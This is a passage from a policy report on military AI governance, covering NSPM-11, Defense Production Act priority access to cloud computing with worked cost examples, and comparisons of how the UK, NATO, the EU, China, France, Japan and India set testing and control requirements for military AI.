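NSPM-11 prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this does not answer Amodei's objection that the law permits too much. The privacy group EPIC complains more broadly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. An agency can comply with the memorandum by following the executive's own interpretation of what is lawful.

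Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits. Under this proposal, the defence and intelligence bills would include the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the revised rules on autonomous weapons and money for independent evaluation. If Congress also prohibited the two uses that Anthropic refused to permit, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them. Anthropic would not need its own clause, and the department could no longer object that a vendor was overriding the law.

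A statute would still need to be enforced. Horowitz mentions concerns that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules, and secrecy would make violations hard to detect. Anthropic's contractual limits had a similar weakness, because the company could not see how the military used Claude. But congressional committees and inspectors general can at least demand classified records.

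Congress is slow to act, and a contractual limit can fill a gap until it does, but such a limit binds only the company that insists on it. When Anthropic refused to give up its two limits, the department could turn to other suppliers. A statute would apply whichever model the department bought.

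## Priority access to computing power in an emergency

In a crisis, other customers may be using the computers that the Defense Department needs to run the AI models it buys. In the AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that the department make agreements with cloud companies and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency.

The White House plan only recommends actions, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* notes. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) incorrectly reported that the plan "grants" the department this access. The White House did not specify how much computing the department should get, at what price, or which customers would have to wait. It is unclear whether the department has signed such an agreement. It doesn't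 have to announce one, and the terms could be a single clause in a larger cloud contract.

### The roadmap and the test range

In NSPM-11, the President told the White House science adviser and the budget director to write a computing roadmap with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies by 3 September 2026. It should give every national security agency "adequate access" to advanced computing, and include new high-security facilities and a test range for national security AI. The President did not define "adequate" or require the officials to publish the roadmap. It is unclear whether they finished it on time.

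The test range resembles the "Virtual Proving Ground" for AI and autonomous systems that the AI Action Plan had recommended. Breaking Defense could not establish whether the plan meant a physical site or a simulation, and the President did not say in NSPM-11 whether the test range and the proving ground are the same project.

Nguyen counts the test range among the things assurance needs, but the range depends on appropriations. Officials could perhaps expand an existing test site. The stopgap law bans new projects (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*), and that ban would probably delay a new site.

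In section 1531 of the 2026 defence policy law, Congress added requirements for data centres on military bases to an earlier roadmap for high-performance computing, according to the Congressional Research Service. But large data centres usually take years to build, so if a war began next year, most of the department's extra computing capacity would have to come from existing commercial machines.

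### Orders that a company must put first

The strongest legal tool for getting that capacity is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and perform them before other work. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let this power expire in 1953. The government can therefore use the Act to make a data centre run federal work first, but not to seize the data centre.

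Orders under Title I carry one of two ratings. A DX order takes priority over a DO order, and both take priority over unrated work. The Defense Department routinely gives its contracts a DO rating, about 300,000 times a year. It reserves DX for programmes that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has designated as most urgent.

Suppose a cloud provider received a rated order for 10,000 accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, it would have to:

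1. Check whether it may refuse. It can reject an order for a service it doesn't offer, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. It can't reject one because unrated customers have already booked the machines.
2. Reply within 15 working days to a DO order or 10 to a DX order. For some emergencies the government can shorten this to a few hours.
3. Reschedule its other work, but only as far as it must to meet the delivery date. If two orders have the same rating, the one it accepted first keeps its place.
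4. Pass the rating on to suppliers of anything it needs for the order, such as network equipment.
5. Charge no more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. The maximum fine of $10,000 is negligible for a large cloud provider, but a court can also imprison the person responsible for up to a year.

The Act bars claims for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from compliance, so a company that obeys has strong protection against lawsuits from the customers it delays. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines after the government pressed it to put military work first. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the protection could cover informal government requests as well as formal rated orders, though a cloud provider would still be safer with a written order.

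The Act probably covers cloud computing. Its definition of services includes any effort needed for national defence programmes, which easily covers renting out accelerators. No court appears to have ruled on this, though, and the regulations have two gaps. A company can refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An AI developer that owns data centres but rents none out could use this exception. A provider could also refuse to run secret workloads if it has never offered that service.

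The government could close the first gap with an allocation order, a stronger measure under Title I that can require companies to set capacity aside. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep masks and gloves in the country. Before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs without such control would cause serious civilian disruption. The government would probably need these findings to make every large provider reserve a fifth of its machines, but probably not to order 10,000 accelerators from one company.

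A data centre also needs electricity, which other agencies control. In December the Interior Department issued its own rules, effective on publication, for rated energy orders, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). During a power shortage, a rated order for computing might be useless without one for energy as well.

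### Whether the Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. It had already lapsed in October and November 2025. The defence policy law for 2026 then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The Senate's draft of the stopgap law moved the date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and the final bill kept that extension (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*).

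If the Act lapses again, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone thinks agencies could arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carry a rating. This is a good reason to sign such a contract for computing before an emergency. The sections on liability and voluntary agreements never expire.

Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, so a permanent lapse is unlikely. But the lapse that began in October 1990 lasted until August 1991 and covered the whole Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush had to rely on other laws to give military orders priority. Those laws mainly concern products and materials, so they would be poorly suited to cloud services.

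In June, Representative Palmer offered an amendment to the 2027 defence policy bill that would extend the Act until 30 September 2031. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved in April by 41 votes to 0, would extend it to the same date. That bill would also restrict the President's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Under current law, the President needs only to consider an order "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. H.R. 7688 would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, extendable by up to 180 days, according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

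### Voluntary agreements and contracts signed in advance

Competing cloud companies that discussed their spare capacity and divided up customers' work could break antitrust law. The Act allows voluntary agreements, under which competitors can cooperate on a defence problem with government supervision. The sponsoring agency consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, and the Attorney General must find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not be enough. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, and against breach of contract claims if they broke the contract mainly because of action they took under the agreement in an emergency.

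The Pentagon is interested in using this power for its supply chains. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, wants companies to "work together, essentially collude" on supply problems, according to Roque's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026). Shipping companies already have a voluntary agreement to supply vessels in wartime. A similar agreement for computing could let a provider move a hospital's work to a competitor when the military needs the provider's machines.

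The third route, and the closest to what the White House recommended, is an ordinary contract that reserves capacity in advance. In 2022 the department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A similar contract could include a priority clause.

| Route | Can the company refuse? | Protection against delayed customers | If the Act lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
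| Rated order | Only on limited grounds | Strong | No new rated contracts |
| Voluntary agreement | Yes | A defence for emergency action | The legal basis remains |
| Advance contract without a rating | Yes, until it signs | Whatever its customer contracts allow | No effect |

The department would do best to combine the routes. An advance contract can fix the price, the response time and the amount of capacity. A DO rating on the same contract would protect the provider from lawsuits. A voluntary agreement could spread the burden among several providers.

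*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic. The threat was legally more doubtful than an order for computing time, because a rated order normally changes a company's schedule, while Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply its model on terms it had rejected. But companies that remember the threat may still want the department to promise in the contract that it won't use priority access to change their terms of use.

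### What airlines agreed to

Since the early 1950s, the United States has run a similar arrangement with airlines called the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines promise passenger and cargo aircraft, with crews, for military transport. In return, they can compete for the military's peacetime transport business.

The airlines commit their aircraft in three stages, which cover a regional crisis, a major war in one region and national mobilisation, in that order. The head of US Transportation Command activates a stage with the approval of the Secretary of Defense. Airlines then have a day or two to get aircraft ready, and their own staff continue to operate them. The military pays for the flights, and government insurance is available if commercial insurers withdraw cover for war zones.

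The department has activated the fleet only three times. For the Gulf War, it activated the first stage in August 1990 and the second in January 1991, and civilian aircraft carried roughly two thirds of the troops and a quarter of the air cargo. It activated the first stage again in 2003 for the invasion of Iraq, and in 2021 to obtain 18 aircraft for the evacuation of Afghanistan. It has never activated the third stage.

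Much of this would work for computing, especially the stages and the peacetime reward. But cloud providers often can't see what their customers' programs do, so they would find it harder to predict the disruption than airlines, which know roughly how many passengers they will strand. Commercial data centres also can't process secret data without preparation, while an aircraft can carry troops with little modification.

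After the Gulf War, some airlines worried that competitors outside the fleet could take their customers during a long activation. Cloud providers have the same concern, because a customer who loses accelerators for a month may move to a company that has not promised the government priority access, and may not come back.

### How an activation would work

A contract first has to define the emergency. Under a 1976 law, the President can declare a national emergency alone, and dozens of declarations are in force at any time. Most of them support economic sanctions, and the oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. A contract that used only the words "national emergency" would therefore apply from the day both sides signed it. A better contract would require a written request from the Secretary of Defense that specifies the operation, the number of accelerators and an end date.

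The provider would then use its idle machines and pause the jobs of customers who had agreed to interruptions. A company training a model can save its progress and resume later. If it saves every four hours and gets no warning, it loses two hours of work on average. With half an hour's notice, it would avoid most of that loss. A service that answers questions from the public has to move elsewhere or slow down.

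Classified work can't simply move to ordinary commercial machines, because secret data needs isolated networks, approved encryption and staff with security clearances. The department could move its unclassified work there within hours, but this would relieve the secret network only if technicians could transfer the freed hardware to it. A faster option is to prepare some halls in commercial data centres during peacetime, with separate cabling and cleared staff, and rent them to ordinary customers until the military needs them. Once those machines had handled secrets, technicians would have to wipe or destroy their storage before civilians could use them again.

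Emergency capacity would also be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11's ban on outside off switches, because the provider would still own the building and its power supply. The department would need to take physical control of the prepared halls or accept that this capacity doesn't fully meet the ban.

The department pays the provider, but the law gives displaced customers very little right to compensation. In 1917 the government ordered the Allegheny Steel Company's entire production for the following year. The Omnia Commercial Company, which had a contract to buy steel from Allegheny below the market price, could no longer get it and sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. Today, a start-up that lost its accelerators would probably get compensation only if the department's agreement or its own cloud contract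 provided for it.

### A provider with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accelerators and the department asks for 40,000 of them for 30 days. The provider has 6,000 spares but keeps 2,000 of them to replace accelerators that break down. It rents out another 24,000 at low prices to customers who accept interruptions, but 4,000 of those accelerators are abroad, where the host government might object. The remaining 70,000 are on firm contracts, including 7,000 used by hospitals and emergency services and 3,000 used by allied governments.

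| Type of capacity | Total | Military takes | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Interruptible | 24,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Firm contracts, hospitals and allies | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Firm contracts, other customers | 60,000 | 16,000 | 44,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

Taking the first 24,000 machines breaks no promises to customers. The other 16,000 come from customers with firm contracts. If hospitals and allies are protected, the remaining firm customers lose about 27% of their capacity, only four percentage points more than if all firm customers shared the loss (about 23%).

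The provider should free the machines by pausing a few whole jobs and leaving the others running, rather than by cutting each customer's job by 27%. A large training job may need all its accelerators to work in sync, so losing a quarter of them could stop it completely.

Suppose firm customers pay $2 an hour for each accelerator and interruptible customers pay $1. Over 30 days the department uses 28.8 million accelerator-hours, which cost $57.6 million at $2 an hour. The provider loses $14.4 million in revenue from interruptible customers and about $23 million from firm customers, so it gains about $20 million overall.

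If each hour on a firm contract were worth $5 to the customer, the displaced customers would get their $2 back but lose the other $3, or about $34.6 million in total. The department would have to pay $72 million, or $2.50 an hour, to cover both these losses and the provider's lost income. Full compensation would therefore raise the price by 25%, not counting the extra electricity for the spare machines. This premium is modest, and without it customers might try to escape the arrangement.

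### Whether the department should have this right

The main argument for priority access is readiness. A commander can't wait 10 working days for a provider to answer a DX order, or several years for a new data centre. Buying enough machines for the worst case would also be wasteful. At an invented price of $40,000 per accelerator, including its share of the building, 40,000 accelerators would cost $1.6 billion. Five years of priority access to the same number would cost about $450 million, assuming a standby fee of five cents an hour per accelerator ($17.5 million a year in total) and one $72 million activation a year. The true difference is smaller because machines the department owned could do useful work all year, but the department probably doesn't need to own enough computing power for its rarest emergency.

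An advance contract also fixes the price for both sides. If a crisis raised the market price from $2 to $4 an hour, the bill for 30 days would rise from $57.6 million to $115.2 million. The rule against overcharging on rated orders would do little to prevent this, because the provider would be charging everyone $4.

The harm to other users depends heavily on preparation. A company that analyses hospital scans may rent accelerators under its own name, and the provider may not know that patients depend on them. The government already assigns priority levels for repairing important telephone and data lines, and hospitals can join that system. A similar register for computing would let providers decide in advance which jobs not to interrupt. Allies can also ask for priority under the supply agreements that many of them have with the United States for military goods, but it is unclear how well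 those agreements would work for cloud services.

Vague triggers are a more serious danger, because presidents have tended to stretch emergency powers. Grabow criticises administrations of both parties in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) for using the Act under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". President Trump invoked it in October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). H.R. 7688's requirement for a declared emergency would help less than it seems to, because a president can declare one alone. Short, fixed time limits and automatic notice to Congress would be better safeguards.

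Priority agreements could also strengthen the largest providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and few smaller companies could promise 40,000 accelerators. Those that couldn't would miss out on the peacetime business that came with the promise. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Defense One that the AI Action Plan as a whole risked creating "national monopolies in AI". The department could let small providers pool their capacity. This would also reduce its dependence on any one company, a risk illustrated in October 2025, when a fault in a single Amazon region disrupted thousands of websites and services.

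Military use can also make a data centre a lawful target. The laws of war allow an attack on a civilian building if its use contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would give a definite advantage. An attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians, but other customers in the building would be in more danger. A contract could require the prepared halls to be in separate buildings. NSPM-11 also gave agencies until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with willing companies, which may include better physical and cyber security for data centres. The AI Action Plan set the higher goal that centres handling the most sensitive data should withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

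Safety research could lose its computing power when the military most needs the research. An enemy is most likely to reveal new attacks during a war, and testers will need computers to reproduce them and check the fixes. AI Forge teams rent cloud capacity or use model credits, so an activation might pause their work along with other civilian jobs. The law doesn't require this pause, because the department could give a research contract the same DO rating as an operational one. The greater risk is that commanders will give all the emergency capacity to operations.

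The department could reserve a small share of the emergency capacity for this work in every agreement. In the example, 2% would be 800 accelerators, leaving 39,200 for operations. If each simulator needs eight accelerators and each trial takes ten minutes, the testers could run 100 simulators at once and finish 30,000 trials in about two days.

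## How other countries set comparable requirements

Few countries other than the United States have laws requiring tests of military AI. Most American allies rely on internal policy, which a minister can change without a vote in parliament. China publishes very little of what it requires of its forces.

### Who must approve what in the United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, contains some of the most detailed public rules. It covers AI bought or built for a defence need, from software that recognises targets to a language model for personnel work. It excludes office assistants if their output poses little risk. The directive uses "must" for duties and "should" for good practice. A team that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The ministry calls the directive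 an "aiming point" because many of the tools needed to follow it did not yet exist when it was published.

Every use of AI needs an ethical risk rating, which determines who approves it. The service or agency running the project normally approves uses with minor or moderate risks. Major risks go to committees that approve requirements and investments across defence. Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

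The rating reflects the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended, an assumption that may be too optimistic. Suppose a targeting aid mistakes an ambulance for an army truck once in 500 images, and its developers expect analysts to catch 99 of every 100 such mistakes. They would rate the project based on one uncaught error in 50,000 images. If tired analysts catch only half, the true figure is one in 1,000, and an official too junior to accept the real risk may have approved the project.

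The UK government's 2022 AI strategy gave military AI no single owner. Under JSP 936, each defence organisation therefore appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board sends the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a yearly assurance statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the first statements, describes the work as being at a "formative stage". The biggest problem reported in every statement was a shortage of qualified people. The senior officers make sure that a process exists but do not test or certify systems themselves, so a statement can be accurate even if a particular system is poor.

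Outsiders can check little of this. The ministry published a summary but not the statements. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of AI ethics cards for defence teams, the toolkit for rating ethical risk is not public either, so outsiders cannot see what separates a major risk from a critical one. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. JSP 936 requires a label on products made with the AI it covers, but the ministry cannot learn from labels alone how many such products it has or how often they are wrong.

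### What the British rules require of a test

The ministry mostly favours measured reliability over explanation. It accepts that individual decisions by a machine-learning system may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. Users must still understand a system well enough for their role. Designing models to give explanations and measures of uncertainty is good practice but not required.

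Testers must cover realistic edge cases, show that the system behaves safely outside the conditions it was designed for, and repeat tests after an update. They must test on different data from what the developers used. The security analysis must include deceptive inputs and poisoned training data, which the US Congress left off its list of threats in section 1512.

The ministry does not set a maximum failure rate. Confidence in a system has to match the harm that a failure could do. Where AI replaces people or older software, the developers may be able to argue that it performs at least as well overall. That comparison can hide a serious weakness. In this invented example, human planners and an AI system each route 1,000 convoys:

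| Route | Convoys | Failures with human planners | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe roads | 900 | 9 | 1 |
| Roads under attack | 100 | 6 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 15 | 13 |

The AI has fewer failures overall but twice as many on roads under attack, where a failure is most likely to kill people. Testers should make the comparison separately for each important condition.

The ministry is still building the means to apply its rules. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary of a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, lists evidence management and human-AI interaction among eight problem areas. The Defence AI Centre has since issued a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon treats as a guide to what suppliers will have to show. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by the Washington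 research centre CSIS, describes a promising "AI Model Arena" that tests models in realistic missions and under attack. But the arena is a pilot without permanent funding, and there is no set process for using its results to monitor systems in service. CSIS also found that the ministry's standard contract terms do not cover training data or model weights.

Meanwhile, buying is getting faster. Since April 2026 a new procurement route has aimed to award AI contracts in three months, whereas contracts above £20 million used to take six and a half years on average. In June the government set up Taskforce RAID, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls but must follow the usual AI assurance processes. Whether it can move quickly and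 still follow those processes will depend largely on qualified testers, and the ministry is short of them.

The UK's rules may soon change. The Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026, but no new version appears to be public. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that officials were planning to update the policy. Panel members wanted more attention to AI agents, cyber security and the ethical risk of not using AI.

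### British money, rivals and computing

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for an immediate shift towards AI and autonomy, and the government accepted all 62 of its recommendations. As a policy review, it takes its force from that acceptance and from the budget. The House of Lords Library notes that the army, navy and air force are each expected to operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment. Ministers announced over £4 billion for autonomous systems with the review, according to the UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*.

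The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan*, which funds the review, lists £300 million for AI projects over four years. Taskforce RAID gets £100 million. Project FRONTIER, which provides software to support decisions, and related work share another £100 million. Army command gets £80 million and underwater surveillance £20 million. None of the money is specifically for interpretability, AI control or adversarial robustness.

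Most of Britain's public research on those aims is civilian. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models, the minister for AI told Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In July 2025 the institute and its partners opened a fund for outside research on keeping AI systems aligned and under control. The fund began with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, enough for roughly 24 AI Forge projects at the first-round cap.

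A civilian institute can publish more than a military laboratory, and it has no weapons programme to protect. Narayan argues for one because government cannot rely only on AI companies to assess their own risks. The drawback is that a civilian institute is further from military use. The institute's findings do not bind the Ministry of Defence, and a test of a commercial model is weak evidence of how that model would perform inside a drone with a damaged camera. AI Forge, by contrast, works on problems set by military users.

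British officials often mention rivals but publish no comparison with them. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary wrote to staff about adopting AI "faster than our adversaries", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). The ministry created an office for net assessment in 2022, but no public instruction requires the office to compare Britain's AI adoption with that of its rivals. The nearest thing to a timetable is in the UK government's *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, where Sir Richard Knighton said defence must be ready to update its assumptions about AI every six months.

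In the investment plan, ministers admit that computing has become a "critical limiting factor". They promise more money for Project FRONTIER and a first version of a secret-level cloud by the end of 2026, but they do not promise a right to commercial computing capacity in a crisis. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers could make emergency regulations to requisition property, probably including a data centre. Such regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and Parliament can reject them sooner.

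A British requisition order would not help if the model came from abroad. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch". These worries have some basis. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and the company then disabled access to them worldwide. NSPM-11 stops companies from switching off a model without the US government's approval, but it does not protect allies from a cutoff ordered by the US government.

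JSP 936 recommends checking whether foreign export controls could stop the ministry from running or modifying its AI. The government also supports domestic suppliers, and named the first two winners of one scheme on 2 December (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory, so current policy falls further short of their proposals on openness.

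### NATO's principles

NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the principle closest to AI control, means that people should be able to detect unintended behaviour in a system and respond, for example by switching it off.

NATO's principles are a political commitment, and the alliance cannot fine a member that breaks them or take its weapon out of service. In the revised AI strategy of July 2024, the allies agreed to build a shared system for testing AI, using a network of test centres in member countries. They also asked for more analysis of how adversaries might use AI, but not for a public comparison of adoption.

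The NATO allies gave a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board the job of turning the principles into checks. In early 2023 the board planned to finish a certification standard by the end of that year. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard as under development in JSP 936, and it is unclear whether the board has finished it. NATO bought an AI system, a version of the Maven Smart System, in 2025 without waiting for the standard.

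### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding and carries large fines, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. EU lawmakers reasoned that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is a better framework for regulating weapons.

The EU AI Act exempts only systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a drone navigation system sold to both an army and a parcel company must meet the Act's rules for the civilian version. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also test them against attack and reduce serious risks before selling them in Europe. An army that buys such a model gets some benefit from that work, but nobody has to repeat the tests after the army adapts it.

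The EU has more influence over military AI through its funding. The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, and one of its AI projects, FaRADAI, works on models that are robust and need little training data. The fund cannot pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control over target selection and engagement. Member states can still build such weapons at their own expense. The European Defence Agency, which helps member states cooperate, published a paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025, but the paper is only advice.

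No EU law clearly gives armed forces priority for computing time. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can require certain chip factories to prioritise some orders during a shortage. That could help armed forces obtain new hardware, but not get immediate access to a data centre.

### What "controllable" means in China

Chinese officials use "controllable" in two main ways. "Independent and controllable" technology is technology that China can make and maintain without a foreign government's permission. "Safe and controllable" AI behaves as intended and remains under human and state authority. A Chinese-made chip can meet the first standard while running a model whose behaviour nobody can predict. American officials similarly blur the distinction between control of a supplier and control of a system.

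Ethical guidelines for civilian AI, issued in 2021 by a committee under China's science ministry, state that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time. A national standards committee added loss of control to its safety framework in 2025. Neither document is a military order. China's Data Security Law leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so Chinese civilian law, much like the EU's, does not extend to the military.

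The clearest official statements on weapons are papers for the United Nations. In 2018 China proposed a narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons, covering only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. A weapon with a working off switch would therefore fall outside it. In 2022 Chinese diplomats called highly autonomous weapons acceptable if people could suspend them at any time and their use complied with the laws of war. "Controllable" in this sense does not require a person to approve each strike. This is close to the meaning in NSPM-11, which also concerns monitoring and correction.

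These papers set out China's positions for other countries, but do not specify what a Chinese weapons tester must do. Since 2022 the Central Military Commission has had general rules for testing equipment, from performance trials to checks in service. State media have summarised them, but there is no public AI test or failure rate to compare with JSP 936. Sam Bresnick's study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found that Chinese defence experts had raised concerns in their journals about unreliable systems, poor data and inadequate testing. It is unknown whether the testing rules address these problems.

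China's main science foundation funds civilian research on explainable AI, but there is no public figure for total military funding of AI control, interpretability and adversarial robustness. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of a growing technological gap and said that the country's armed forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It did not include the measurements behind that judgement.

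China has the broadest power over civilian computing. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, once the state has ordered mobilisation, it can requisition civilian facilities and equipment if its reserves cannot meet the need in time. Organisations must comply, and the state must return what it can and compensate owners for direct losses. The law does not mention cloud services, but its wording is broad enough to cover a data centre. The state can take the machines themselves, whereas an American rated order only gives the government priority over other customers. The army would still face the same practical problem of running secret work on commercial computers.

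### France, Japan and India

France's defence ministry created an AI agency in 2024 with a budget of about €300 million a year, and has since acquired a classified supercomputer for military AI. France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows autonomous functions under human command. A 2023 law lets the government requisition goods and services when there is a serious threat, and order companies to prioritise military contracts. The law resembles the US Defense Production Act but doesn't need regular renewal.

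Japan's defence acquisition agency issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials first sort projects by how much the AI affects a weapon's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, which rejects lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, followed by a technical review of things like reliability and whether operators understand the system. Putting the legal review first is sensible because it can stop an unlawful project before anyone pays for testing. But the guidelines cover development, so a finished product bought from abroad could escape both reviews.

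India's armed forces received a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. India has not published pass marks or named an official who must refuse a system that fails. It has set aside one billion rupees a year, about $12 million, for military AI projects of all kinds.

In the table, "nothing public" means that no rule or figure is openly available. A secret one may exist.

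| Country or body | Main instrument | Binding force | Research money | Computing provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | JSP 936 | Binds ministry staff | About £27 million in a civilian fund; nothing public for defence alone | Own projects; general emergency powers |
| NATO | Principles of 2021, strategy of 2024 | Political commitment | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| European Union | AI Act; defence fund rules | Act exempts military AI; fund rules bind recipients | Part of €7.3 billion | Priority for some chip orders |
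| China | Military testing rules; mobilisation law | Both binding; full testing rules not public | Civilian programme; nothing public for the military | Requisition after mobilisation |
| France | Policy on autonomous weapons; law of 2023 | Policy binds the ministry; law binds companies | Part of about €300 million a year | Classified supercomputer; requisition and priority orders |
| Japan | Development guidelines of 2025 | Internal rules for development projects | Nothing public | Nothing public |
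| India | Evaluation framework of 2024 | Guidance | Part of about $12 million a year | Nothing public |

### Whether allies should share test standards

Allies could save a lot of money by sharing tests. Suppose five allies buy the same reconnaissance drone, and each would spend £3 million on identical trials and £1 million on tests for local conditions. Separate programmes would cost £20 million in total. If the allies ran the identical trials once, they would pay £8 million.

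Under a long-standing agreement, NATO members already let inspectors in a supplier's country check the quality of ordinary equipment on behalf of an allied buyer. AI is harder to check this way because, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues, test evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only as far as the version, conditions, sampling and measures match real operations. For example, a drone that finds vehicles in tests in Spain may miss them in Norwegian snow.

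A common standard's effect on safety depends on whether allies treat it as a minimum or a target. In this example, five allies connect their AI systems, and an enemy who breaks into any one of them can feed false reports to the rest. The chances of a break-in are invented, and the break-ins are assumed to be independent of each other.

| Arrangement | Four stronger allies, each | Weakest ally | Chance that at least one fails |
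|---|---|---|---|
| No common standard | 1% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Standard of 3%, stronger allies keep their own | 1% | 3% | 6.8% |
| Standard of 3%, everyone relaxes to it | 3% | 3% | 14.1% |

A modest minimum halves the risk, even though four of the five already exceed it. If those four cut their own testing to the minimum, the group ends up slightly worse off than it started. This is a real danger because NATO decides by consensus, which gives its least willing member strong bargaining power over the standard. A finance ministry may also ask why its army pays for more than the alliance requires.

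Under Britain's JSP 936, officers who want to use foreign AI must satisfy themselves that it meets British policy, so an ally's certificate could supply evidence but not replace their decision. The duty is weaker when Britain shares its own AI, because officers only "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner's use would be in line with British policy.

Allies could agree on test methods and a format for evidence, and let each country set its pass mark above a common minimum. They would need to exchange results for each condition, such as snow or jamming, because Norway could not tell from a pass certificate alone whether Spain had tested in snow. Some results would have to stay secret, since an enemy could also use a list of failed conditions. Each country should keep some of its own attacks out of the shared test, so that a supplier cannot train its system for all of them.

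The United States would have great influence over any shared standard, because many allies use its models. Analysts at Fudan University expect Washington to make its partners accept American technical and security standards. Allies with their own testers could still test a model before relying on it and refuse it if it failed. Smaller allies could pool their testers, which would cost less than building rival models.

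## The case for and against mandates as a whole

Every mandate takes time or money. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the US military that it could not spare the time. Others argue that suppliers and commanders will do too little safety work unless the government requires it.

### Why a government might require safety work

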